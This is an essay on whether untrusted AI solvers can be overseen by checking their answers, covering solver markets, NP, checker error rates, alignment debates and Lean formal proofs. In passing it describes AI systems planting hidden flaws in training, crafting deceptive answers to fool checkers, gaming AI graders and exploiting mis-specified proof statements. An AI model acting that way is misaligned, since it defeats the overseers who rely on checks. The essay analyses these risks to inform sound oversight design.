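# Delegating hard decisions to untrusted AI solvers by checking their answers

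## What it means to let others solve and only check

In February 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published the essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. It describes a way to use AI systems for decisions without trusting any of them. Anyone may submit answers to a question, whether a company with a large model, a hobbyist with a script, or a person working alone. A process run by people then verifies the answers, which is easier than producing them. Buterin compares this to sudoku. Filling in a hard grid can take an hour, but checking a finished one only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, and the check works just as well when the solver is dishonest.

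A *solver* is any person, program or combination of them that submits an answer, whatever its motives. The *checker* is the trusted process that accepts or rejects answers. In a *solver market*, anyone may submit an answer, and the checker's verdict determines who gets paid. The *verification gap* is the difference in effort between finding a good answer and recognising one. Without a gap, delegating has little point, because the trusted party could solve the problem with the same effort as checking an answer.

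### Six districts and six sites

Suppose a city has six districts in a ring, numbered 1 to 6, and six sites where it could build an ambulance station. An ambulance from each site reaches two neighbouring districts within eight minutes.

| Site | Districts within eight minutes |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 3 |
| C | 3, 4 |
| D | 4, 5 |
| E | 5, 6 |
| F | 6, 1 |

The city wants to know how few stations reach every district.

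A solver submits the plan A, C, E, with a note that A covers districts 1 and 2, C covers 3 and 4, and E covers 5 and 6. The checker looks up each of those six claims in the table, finds them all true and is done. It doesn't matter how the solver found the plan. The note is an example of a *certificate*, extra information that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm it with little work.

It takes six look-ups to confirm that three stations are enough. Showing that three is the *fewest* takes a separate argument. On this map the argument is short. Each station reaches two districts, so two stations reach at most four. On an irregular map there may be no argument that short.

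The solver has to choose among all the possible plans. Each site is either in the plan or out of it, so six sites allow 2⁶ = 64 plans, and each additional site doubles that number. With 30 sites there are about a billion plans and with 40 about a trillion, while checking a plan still takes one look-up per district.

### Why an open market, and why simple rules

The city could instead pick the best available model, describe what it wants and build whatever the model recommends. One trouble with this is that a single decision-maker is a fixed target. Later in 2025, as the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported, Buterin warned that if an AI allocates funding, people will try every trick to make it hand over all the money. The warning was a response to Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, who had shown how an attacker could use a new ChatGPT feature to steal a user's confidential information.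 Buterin's remedy was an open market of competing models with a human jury to evaluate them. A trick that fools one model may fail on its rivals, and model authors have a reason to find and repair faults quickly. (How much this helps depends on how different the rivals really are. If most entrants run the same few models underneath, one trick may fool them all.)

Another reason is that nobody knows in advance which solver will do best. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced a working solver market, better.codes, on the premise that no single set-up of AI agents is optimal across an open problem. Participants use their own agents to try to prove stronger security guarantees for a kind of cryptographic proof system. The organisers fix the theorem statement and the checking software,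 and solvers may write only in a designated part of the project. One program compares each submitted theorem with the fixed statement to make sure that nobody has proved something easier, and then Lean, a proof-checking program, checks the proof. Because of these checks, nobody has to decide which agents are trustworthy. Accepted proofs become public so that the next solver can build on them.

The argument for simple rules is older than Buterin's essay on steering wheels. Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, first published on the site Nakamoto, defined a mechanism as an algorithm plus incentives. Such a mechanism is *credibly neutral* if anyone can see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against particular people. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes (ETH is Ethereum's currency). "Bob gets 1000 coins", because Bob has written a lot of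 code, fails, even if Bob deserves the coins. Buterin gave four rules for building one:

1. Write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism.
2. Make the rules public, and let the public verify that the operator follows them.
3. Keep it simple.
4. Change it rarely.

The third rule matters most. A designer who wants a certain result can probably find settings that produce it when a mechanism has fifty interacting parameters, but favouring a narrow group is much harder with only one or two. The fourth rule follows from the third, since each change gives the designer another chance to help friends, with newer information about who stands to gain. A large language model is far more complex than a two-parameter rule, and whoever trains it or writes its instructions has plenty of room to favour someone. By contrast, "the valid plan with the fewest stations wins" fits on one line, and a losing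 solver can rerun the check independently.

Buterin did not claim that neutrality is ever total or sufficient. Block rewards favour people with cheap electricity, and a solver market will likewise favour people with a lot of computing power. A perfectly neutral mechanism can still be terrible, so it also has to solve the problem, and sometimes an imperfectly neutral one is the best available for a while. The better.codes challenge itself bends the fourth rule, because the Ethereum Foundation reserves the right to adjust evaluation and payments during the challenge.

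Another tension between the two essays matters more for anyone building such a market. Buterin's example of a mechanism that is *not* credibly neutral is a government committee that hands out $1 billion to people trying to cure cancer. A human jury that judges submissions looks much like that committee. So the neutrality argument is strongest where the checker is mechanical, as with the ambulance table, and weakens as the checker has more discretion. A jury still has a narrower job than the committee, since it evaluates answers that others have produced and can do so under published rules.

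### NP, and how far the analogy goes

Sudoku and the ambulance question both belong to a family that computer scientists call NP. NP is a class of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. Formally, there is a checking relation R, computable in polynomial time, and a constant k such that

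the answer for input x is yes ⇔ there is some y with |y| ≤ |x|ᵏ for which R(x, y) holds.

For the city, x is the table together with a number of stations, y is a plan, and R(x, y) holds if the plan uses at most that many stations and reaches every district. The definition requires short certificates only for yes-answers. "No two stations are enough" is a no-answer, and for the hardest questions in NP, most researchers doubt that no-answers have short certificates.

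*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But to check a proposed list of 300 names, a program only has to look up each of the 44,850 pairs.

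P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem, which Stephen Cook posed in 1971, is whether every question in NP is also in P, meaning that a computer can quickly solve anything it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it either way. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance that P and NP differ at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

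That 96% is a poor basis for a solver market. P and NP concern how effort grows, in the worst case, as inputs get longer without limit, whereas a city has one map of fixed size. As Basu and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, a proof that P equals NP might not supply a shortcut fast enough to use. A proof that they differ would not settle whether any particular planning problem is hard.

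The doubling count of plans also doesn't show that solving is hard. On the ring, anyone can see that every second site is enough. Finding the cheapest road network that connects a set of towns also involves an enormous number of candidates, yet Aaronson reports a new method, with main ideas generated by AI, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map. The same post mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain NP problems need time that grows exponentially with their size. The general form of the ambulance question, where a site may reach any set of districts, is among the hardest problems in NP, but even there the number of plans is only the number that the crudest search would have to go through.

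In practice, the verification gap depends on which tools exist. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow observed that AI already delivers much of what a proof of P = NP once promised, including proofs of hard theorems. He asked what, apart from breaking codes, P = NP would still let anyone do that they can't already do by other means. This progress seems to make checking more important. If powerful solvers are easy to get but nobody can vouch for them, finding an answer is no longer the main difficulty, and what matters is how much effort *trusted* checking takes compared with *trusted* solving.

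The biggest difference is that R is a program that never misjudges a certificate. Many decisions people would like to delegate have no such program. A looser idea from an earlier blog post, Aaronson's *The NP genie*, fits these decisions better. Aaronson imagined a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which any competent person can examine without relying on the genie's word. For example, if the genie gave coordinates for the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, a search team could go and look.

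The genie is a generous stand-in for a solver market because it would find the evidence if there were any. When the genie offers none, we can infer that none exists, whereas a market may offer none because nobody looked very hard.

Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, commenting on Aaronson's post, raised the more serious problem that people are poor verifiers. A hostile genie could offer a plan that sounds to people as if it would solve climate change but would not. Stephens-Davidowitz thought the difficulty would remain even if the genie were asked instead to design a fusion plant with stated efficiency and safety limits. The objection applies only weakly to a table of travel times, but strongly to a question like "which plan is best for the city?", where the only available R is somebody's opinion.

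### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

If the checker can make mistakes, we need to know two error rates. The *false acceptance rate*, called the soundness error in the theory of proofs, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The *false rejection rate*, or completeness error, is the share of right answers that it rejects. A checker can easily bring the first rate to zero by rejecting every answer, or the second by accepting every answer.

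There are 20 ways to choose three of the ring's six sites. Only two of these plans, ACE and BDF, reach every district, so the other 18 are wrong. Suppose a checker skips district 6. It accepts both right plans, but also two wrong ones, ABD and ACD, which reach every district except the sixth. Its false acceptance rate is 2 out of 18, or about 11%.

If solvers submit each of the 20 plans equally often, the checker accepts four of them, and two of those are wrong. Only 11% of the wrong plans get through, but half of the accepted plans are wrong, and someone about to build stations needs to know the second figure.

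The 11% figure is also correct only if solvers choose blindly. Suppose one solver owns the land at both A and D and has noticed what the checker skips. The two wrong plans that the checker accepts both use A and D, which neither right plan does. This solver will submit one of those wrong plans every time, so the false acceptance rate for its submissions is 100%. *Selection pressure* is the tendency of many or clever solvers to find the wrong answers that a checker accepts, and an open market encourages it.

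For an example of false rejection, suppose the checker looks at every district but uses a table made before a new road let ambulances from E reach district 6. It accepts B, D, F but rejects A, C, E, so it turns away one of the two right plans. The city still gets a good plan if someone submits B, D, F, but a solver who submits A, C, E isn't paid and may not submit again.

There are four kinds of check for real questions, and each can fail in its own way. In a *proof*, the solver supplies a certificate and a program checks it step by step, as with the six look-ups. In a *challenge*, the checker questions the solver, or rival solvers try to find a fault in the answer, for instance by naming a district that the plan leaves out. In *sampled judgement*, people closely examine a random selection of answers and use the results to decide how far to rely on the rest. Buterin's version is called distilled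 human judgement. A check by *later outcome* compares the answer with what happens, here by timing real ambulances after the stations open. This approach includes futarchy, in which bets on measured results guide a decision.

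## Judging whether a question is easier to check than to answer

These checks are worth building only for questions with a verification gap. To find out whether a question has one, we can ask what a solver could add to its answer to settle whether it is right, and how long a trusted person would need to go through that material. Both depend mostly on the kind of claim the answer makes.

| Claim | What would settle it | In the ambulance decision |
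|---|---|---|
| This works | The answer itself, perhaps with a certificate | "Stations at A, C and E reach all six districts" |
| Nothing works, or this is best | An argument that covers every alternative | "No two stations reach all six districts" |
| This will turn out well | Time | "Ambulances will arrive within eight minutes on nine calls out of ten" |
| This is what we want | Somebody's judgement | "Eight minutes is the right limit" |

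The wording often gives the kind away. "Best", "cheapest" and "no" make a claim about everything the solver did *not* submit. So does "safe", which sounds like a description of one thing but means that no course of events ends in harm. A future tense points to a forecast, and "should" or "fair" to a judgement. (A claim that nothing better exists sometimes has a short certificate, as on the ring, but nobody can rely on finding one.)

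Most real decisions mix these kinds, so it is better to sort the parts than the whole. Finding a plan that covers the map is a search for something that works, and the city can hand it to strangers at once. The table of travel times is trickier because its entries are forecasts, even though they look like plain data. The row for site A predicts that ambulances will get from there to districts 1 and 2 within eight minutes in future traffic. A plan can pass all six look-ups and still fail because of a bad forecast. The city also has to decide how much money a minute is worth and whether a crowded district should count for more than a quiet one, and it can't look up those answers in any table.

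The city can sometimes replace a hard claim with an easier one. It may not need the best plan, only one that costs less than its current plan and still reaches everybody. The claim that a plan does this is a claim that something works. In an open market, rival solvers keep supplying such improvements, but the last accepted plan may be far from the best without anyone knowing.

### Wei's five criteria

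A question can be checkable in principle and still be awkward to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, listed five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to verify many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
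5. It is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Covering the map meets all five conditions if the city ranks valid plans by cost. "This is what we want" usually fails the first condition, and "this will turn out well" fails the second because the outcome won't be known for months or years.

Wei was writing about training AI by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, and expected AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Someone buying a single answer would weigh the list differently. A city that builds its stations once can spend a week checking a proposal, so speed matters less, unless it has thousands of entries to check. It matters more that the check closely tracks quality, because the city can't easily move a badly placed station.

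In some of Wei's examples, checking an answer is no easier than producing one, or is harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose but years to test. Wei's remedy is to do some of the work beforehand. Anyone can mark a competition problem with an answer key, or check code with a good set of test cases. The travel table does the same for the ambulance question. The trusted party has to do this preparation, so it makes most sense when many answers will go through the same check.

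Another of the examples seems to overstate how easy checking is. Wei observes that engineers need years to write a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. That's true if "works" means that photos load. But a layperson can't verify that no attacker can read private messages, because that requires ruling out every possible attack. A lot of the argument about delegating to AI comes from confusing these two kinds of claims.

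### The argument for delegating, premise by premise

"Checking is easier than solving, so we can delegate to solvers we do not trust" is too short to be valid. It needs something like these four premises:

1. Checking an answer takes much less effort than finding one.
2. With that effort, the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, even one that a solver designed to pass.
3. The checker can turn away any answer it is unsure about, at a cost we can bear.
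4. Solvers can find right answers that are also easy to check.

If all four conditions hold, the solvers' motives don't matter much. The slogan covers only the first, which compares the effort of checking with the effort of answering. But an easy check can still miss errors. Glancing at a banknote takes far less effort than printing one, but a glance can miss a forgery.

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that checking an answer generally takes less effort than producing one. Leike hoped that AI systems could do most of the research on making AI safe while people evaluated the results. Apart from the complexity class NP, the evidence came from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Employers spend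 far less time evaluating work than their staff spend doing it, and if those evaluations were uninformative, companies that skipped them should be outperforming the rest.

Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while reviewing it takes 12 hours (four reviews of three hours each). Yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

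The reviews seem to carry real information, but less than the 77% agreement suggests. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by separate lotteries would both accept 1/16 of them and both reject 9/16, so they would agree 62.5% of the time without reading anything. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong if they share a prejudice. Leike claimed only that evaluation is easier for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS, and left open whether the papers advance science.

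Leike also named exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog picture. Answers designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer unaware of this trick would see nothing wrong with the code. Leike has since said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that the field is still working "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman yet.

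### A program that stops

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people think checking is easier than solving because they consider a biased sample of problems. Their examples come from NP, where solutions are easy to verify by definition, so the examples can only show that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*.

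Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop, but no method can correctly determine whether every program halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this has little to do with delegation. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can comply by making one twelve inches tall. If somebody brings you a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller one instead of buying precise instruments and worrying about what "tall" means. Likewise, if you want a program that halts, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter suggested requiring a proof that the program halts, and rejecting any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

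The two error rates explain why this works. Take a checker that accepts only programs with no loops and no recursive calls (a recursive call is part of a program calling itself). Its false acceptance rate is zero, since such a program runs out of instructions and stops. Its false rejection rate is very high, because most useful programs contain loops. But an honest solver who only has to supply some halting program can leave out the loops. The approach fails the buyer only when the job needs a program so complicated that no right answer is easy to check.

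Wentworth's example shows that the slogan isn't true in general, but Christiano's reply shows that a buyer often doesn't need it to be. That reply works only if the buyer can tell when an answer is doubtful. Wentworth answered that an adversary will search for exactly the "cases which will fool not only my verifier, but myself", and the buyer won't send those back.

### What an adversary changes

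Suppose a plan for a large city rests on 1,000 travel times and the checker has time to verify 100 of them, picked at random. If a careless solver got 50 of the times wrong, the chance that the checker misses all 50 is under 1%. A dishonest solver chooses where to put the error, so it may need only one false figure. The checker misses that figure 90% of the time, even though the verification gap is the same in both cases.

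Wentworth explained away the everyday examples in a similar way. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either. Both accepted that checkers miss a good deal of fraud, but Christiano thought a meaningful chance of being caught is enough for delegation. That seems right for solvers who have something to lose and will want to be hired again. It is much less reassuring if a single success is worth more to the solver than all future payments, or if the first undetected error is disastrous.

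Christiano's better argument was that the checker doesn't have to find the flaw alone. Telling whether a large program has a security hole is very hard, but confirming a hole that somebody points to is usually easy. Leike made the same point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, imagining one language model that writes a code base and another that points out possible bugs to a human. In the city's case, there is no certificate that the whole plan is free of errors, but a rival solver can name the one false travel time, and the checker can confirm the error with a single look-up.

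One commenter asked Christiano how the process could ever end if an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI then reports another. When the reports stop, there may be no problems left, or the AI may have missed one, or it may have found one and not reported it. I don't see how the reports alone could distinguish these cases, so any conclusion that no problems remain has to rest on how hard the AI looked and what it stood to gain.

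There is also the question of whether people would recognise every flaw once somebody showed it to them. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly with some pointing. Christiano had not seen an attack that took great expertise or time to recognise, and asked for examples. Wentworth thought their absence was weak evidence, since a flaw that people can't recognise is one they would not expect to notice. Wentworth also pointed to juries, which hear lawyers on both sides take apart each other's case and still get things wrong. (Another commenter replied that jurors may simply not understand the criteria, or may ignore them.)

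Christiano treated the question as one of degree, asking whether there are flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm after somebody points them out. If the explanation fails to persuade, the critic can show that the flaw is real by breaking into the system. This works well for software and for travel times, which anyone can measure again. It doesn't work for a dispute about what the city should want, because no such demonstration is possible. The contest entries are also small programs written by humans, so they are weak evidence of what a much more capable solver could hide.

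### The goods in Wentworth's house

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument from programs to household objects. Wentworth expects that someone who picks a random object in their house, such as the keyboard, the water bottle or the desk, and researches it in depth will usually find a flaw that they never noticed, that makes their life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. For example, a desk and screen can hold the neck at a slightly awkward angle. The soreness comes later, and tracing it to the desk takes some thought. Because buyers don't notice such flaws in the shop, makers have no reason to remove them.

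Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this argues against the claim that verification is easy, which nobody needs, rather than the claim that it is easier than generation. Unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator would count against the second claim only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing the flaws. Another commenter could tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without having any idea how to make one. A third doubted the premise, having usually found, on learning more about a popular product, that its makers had been cleverer than expected. Wentworth conceded that the claim about household goods is testable but would take a lot of effort to test. Nobody in the exchange had tested it, so it rests on impressions.

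(Christiano did not reply. A commenter who knew Christiano's views denied that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, giving hiring as an example of something Christiano regards as hard to verify.)

Shah seems clearly right about the logic. For nearly everyone, buying a flawed refrigerator is better than building one. But Wentworth has identified a problem for anyone designing a solver market, which is that solvers are paid for whatever the checker can detect. If the checker tests only coverage and cost, solvers have no incentive to prevent the stations from flooding. A larger verification gap doesn't solve this, because flooding isn't part of the check.

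Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage an unseen flaw can do. A bad desk gives its owner a sore neck, and the next desk can be better. Wentworth was worried about powerful AI systems, where a single property that is both essential for survival and hard to verify would be enough to block outsourcing. The obvious candidate is whether the system is deceptive. We can decide whether to delegate by comparing a checked answer with what we would manage ourselves, but to decide whether to act on the answer, we need to know how often it is wrong and how bad that would be.

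Wentworth also argued that nobody could write down a condition that picks out the best refrigerator according to Wentworth's own long-term values. Even a formal proof wouldn't help, because Wentworth couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. As one commenter pointed out, this difficulty is different from a lack of computing power. We can describe a slow method that would solve a hard counting problem, but we have not yet said what a solution to the refrigerator problem is. The refrigerator question belongs with the questions about what we want, and comparing the effort of solving it with the effort of checking it makes little sense until somebody has made it definite.

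### Measuring the gap in AI systems

Most of this dispute relied on examples. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap for mathematical proofs. They had three AI models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems in numbered steps. Mathematical experts then marked each step, counting it as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. The experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and judged 1,080 of them, or 58%, correct. Then 29 AI models tried to reproduce the experts' marks.

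In one analysis, Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models check its own solutions. They compared the *solve rate*, the share of steps the model got right, with the *verification rate*, the share of steps it judged accurately. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, which they took as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Imagine a checker that calls every step correct without reading it. It judges all the right steps correctly and all the wrong steps incorrectly, so its verification rate *equals* the solve rate on every solution. More generally, let s be the share of steps that are right, t the share of right steps that the checker accepts, and n the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Then

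verification rate − solve rate = [s·t + (1 − s)·n] − s = (1 − s)·n − s·(1 − t).

The first term counts the mistakes that the checker catches, and the second counts its false alarms. A verification rate above the solve rate therefore means only that the checker catches more mistakes than it raises false alarms. The comparison doesn't measure effort, and the checker can still have a very high false acceptance rate.

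So how far do real models get beyond the checker that never reads? The published rates for all 1,860 steps give these figures:

| Checker | Steps judged correctly | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 87% |

The best models comfortably beat the baseline of judging steps without reading them. Llama-3.3-70B beats it by three points while accepting nine out of ten wrong steps, and Qwen2.5-7B scores below the baseline.

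A solver market would accept or reject whole solutions, which makes the checker's job harder. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were right from start to finish, and the errors in the rest were natural mistakes that no solver had tried to hide. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the correct solutions and 10 flawed ones, so 22% of the solutions it accepted were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41 correct solutions and 65 flawed ones, so 61% were wrong.

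These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best checkers can do now. But mistakes by better solvers may also be harder to catch. All three models most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. More thinking per step helped the checkers much more than a majority vote over up to 16 quick readings by a small model, which barely helped.

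If the only checker we trust is a person, checking can take longer than solving, even in mathematics. The human markers took 90 minutes on average to mark one solution, and reviewing the marks took another 63, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most about 15 minutes to produce a solution.

Experts can agree on whether an Olympiad proof is correct, but comparing research proposals takes judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' label on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for human experts. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models were not distinguishable from chance.

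The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it describes only the clear cases. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers score 135 proposals, all written by an AI model. At first the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. The 77% comes from the benchmark, which keeps only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. A jury asked to rank two ordinary proposals would have given a solver market almost no reliable information.

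Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they put different weights on importance, novelty and tractability. So their judgements depended partly on forecasts, which later experiments could settle, and partly on what each expert wanted.

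Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt well, despite instructions not to focus on that. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. That may well explain part of the results, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason.

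If a market used an AI model as its checker, solvers could learn to exploit the model's biases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, but we should expect the same behaviour from any solver paid according to such a grader's ratings.

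## Writing down what counts as an acceptable answer

Checking answers against a written rule is less vulnerable to flattery than having an AI grade them, but a solver can still satisfy the rule without giving its author what they wanted. The checker can test only the *specification*, which is the exact written condition, and not the intention behind it.

Suppose the city requires every district to be within eight minutes of a station and takes its travel times from a year of average traffic. The drive from site C to district 4 takes 6 minutes for 20 hours of the day and 11 minutes in the four busiest hours. The average is

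(20 × 6 + 4 × 11) / 24 ≈ 6.8 minutes,

so the table lists district 4 under site C, and the plan A, C, E passes. But at rush hour people in district 4 wait 11 minutes, because no other station in the plan is meant to reach them.

Nobody cheated, and the checker worked as designed. Its false acceptance rate against the specification is zero, but it still accepted an answer that was wrong for the city, and running the same check more carefully would not have helped. The city can change the rule to "within eight minutes in the slowest hour of an ordinary weekday", but that leaves open whether the clock starts when the phone rings or when the ambulance leaves, and what happens if the ambulance is already out on a call. Every unmeasured trip will also pass if the software stores it as zero minutes.

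### What Lean does and does not establish

Mathematics is a good place to study this gap because the rest of the checking there is so strong. In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. A core program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof is valid and that the steps establish the statement. (The kernel can have bugs of its own. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, described the extra checkers that Lean gained after AI agents proved good at finding them.)

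The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural-looking version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

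This mistake does little harm in a market that pays only for proofs, because no proof of a false statement will pass the check and somebody will eventually ask why. If the market also pays for disproofs, the first solver to notice the zeros collects the prize. A mistake that makes a statement *easier* than intended is worse, because valid proofs of the wrong statement will pass the check.

So the buyer has to read the statement but can leave the proof to the machine. This saves a great deal of reading for Fermat's theorem, whose statement takes a couple of lines, while Anthropic's formal proof runs to 13 million lines of code. The buyer has more to read when the statement depends on long definitions. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines to state. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification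 of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

The post adds that the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence against some errors. If a definition garbled one of the groups on the list, the real group would be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if the definition of "simple" were mistakenly so strict that few groups qualified, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a proof would be very weak evidence that the statement was right.

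The largest test so far of what "checked in Lean" means came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also reported that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting some statements and repairing some proofs.

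About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena, none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is only weak evidence that Lean helps, because all three withdrawals trace back to one error, which could easily have fallen by chance among the 55% of manuscripts without code. A better argument for Lean is that its kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, provided the code covered that part of the argument.

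The code often covers less than the paper. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who learns that a paper "comes with Lean code" will probably assume the code proves the result in the title. The post's author had no reason to think the other statements would turn out wrong, but as of mid-November nobody had systematically compared them with the papers.

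### Proofs of the wrong Erdős problem

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand math problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. AI systems have solved many of them, but some of the solutions answer a different question from the one intended.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind, sorts such failures by where the mistake occurred. Sometimes the original wording is fine but the *translation* into code is wrong. Other times the original is *underspecified* because its author left out something readers were supposed to fill in, or the *source* itself isn't what its author meant. An ambulance rule can go wrong in the same ways. A programmer might type 18 minutes instead of 8, the council might write "eight minutes" without naming an hour, or it might ask for fast arrival when it wanted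 more patients to survive.

The formal statement of Erdős Problem 480 contained a translation error, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, exploited it to find a trivial proof. The mathematician John Baez noted this when correcting an earlier post about AI and Erdős problems.

Problem 978 was underspecified. It asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that no prime power pᵏ⁻² divides. For some polynomials, one such prime power divides every value, so the answer is trivially no. Any mathematician would have excluded those polynomials without being told to. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean revealed the missing conditions, and the website now states them.

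Problem 124, which Aristotle solved in November 2025, shows how a source can mislead. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one is in a 1996 paper he wrote with three co-authors, and the easier one is in two problem collections from 1997. Aristotle proved the easier one, with an argument that Bloom put at the level of a mathematical competition, and the proof appears to settle nothing about the harder one. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997. If so, the proof correctly answers a question that Erdős wrote down but may never have meant to ask.

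Other cases are harder to classify. AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-searching AI agent, tried all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures collection and resolved nine, which belong to seven problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. The agent settled only a variant of problem 138. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several standard definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the problem is still open under a third.

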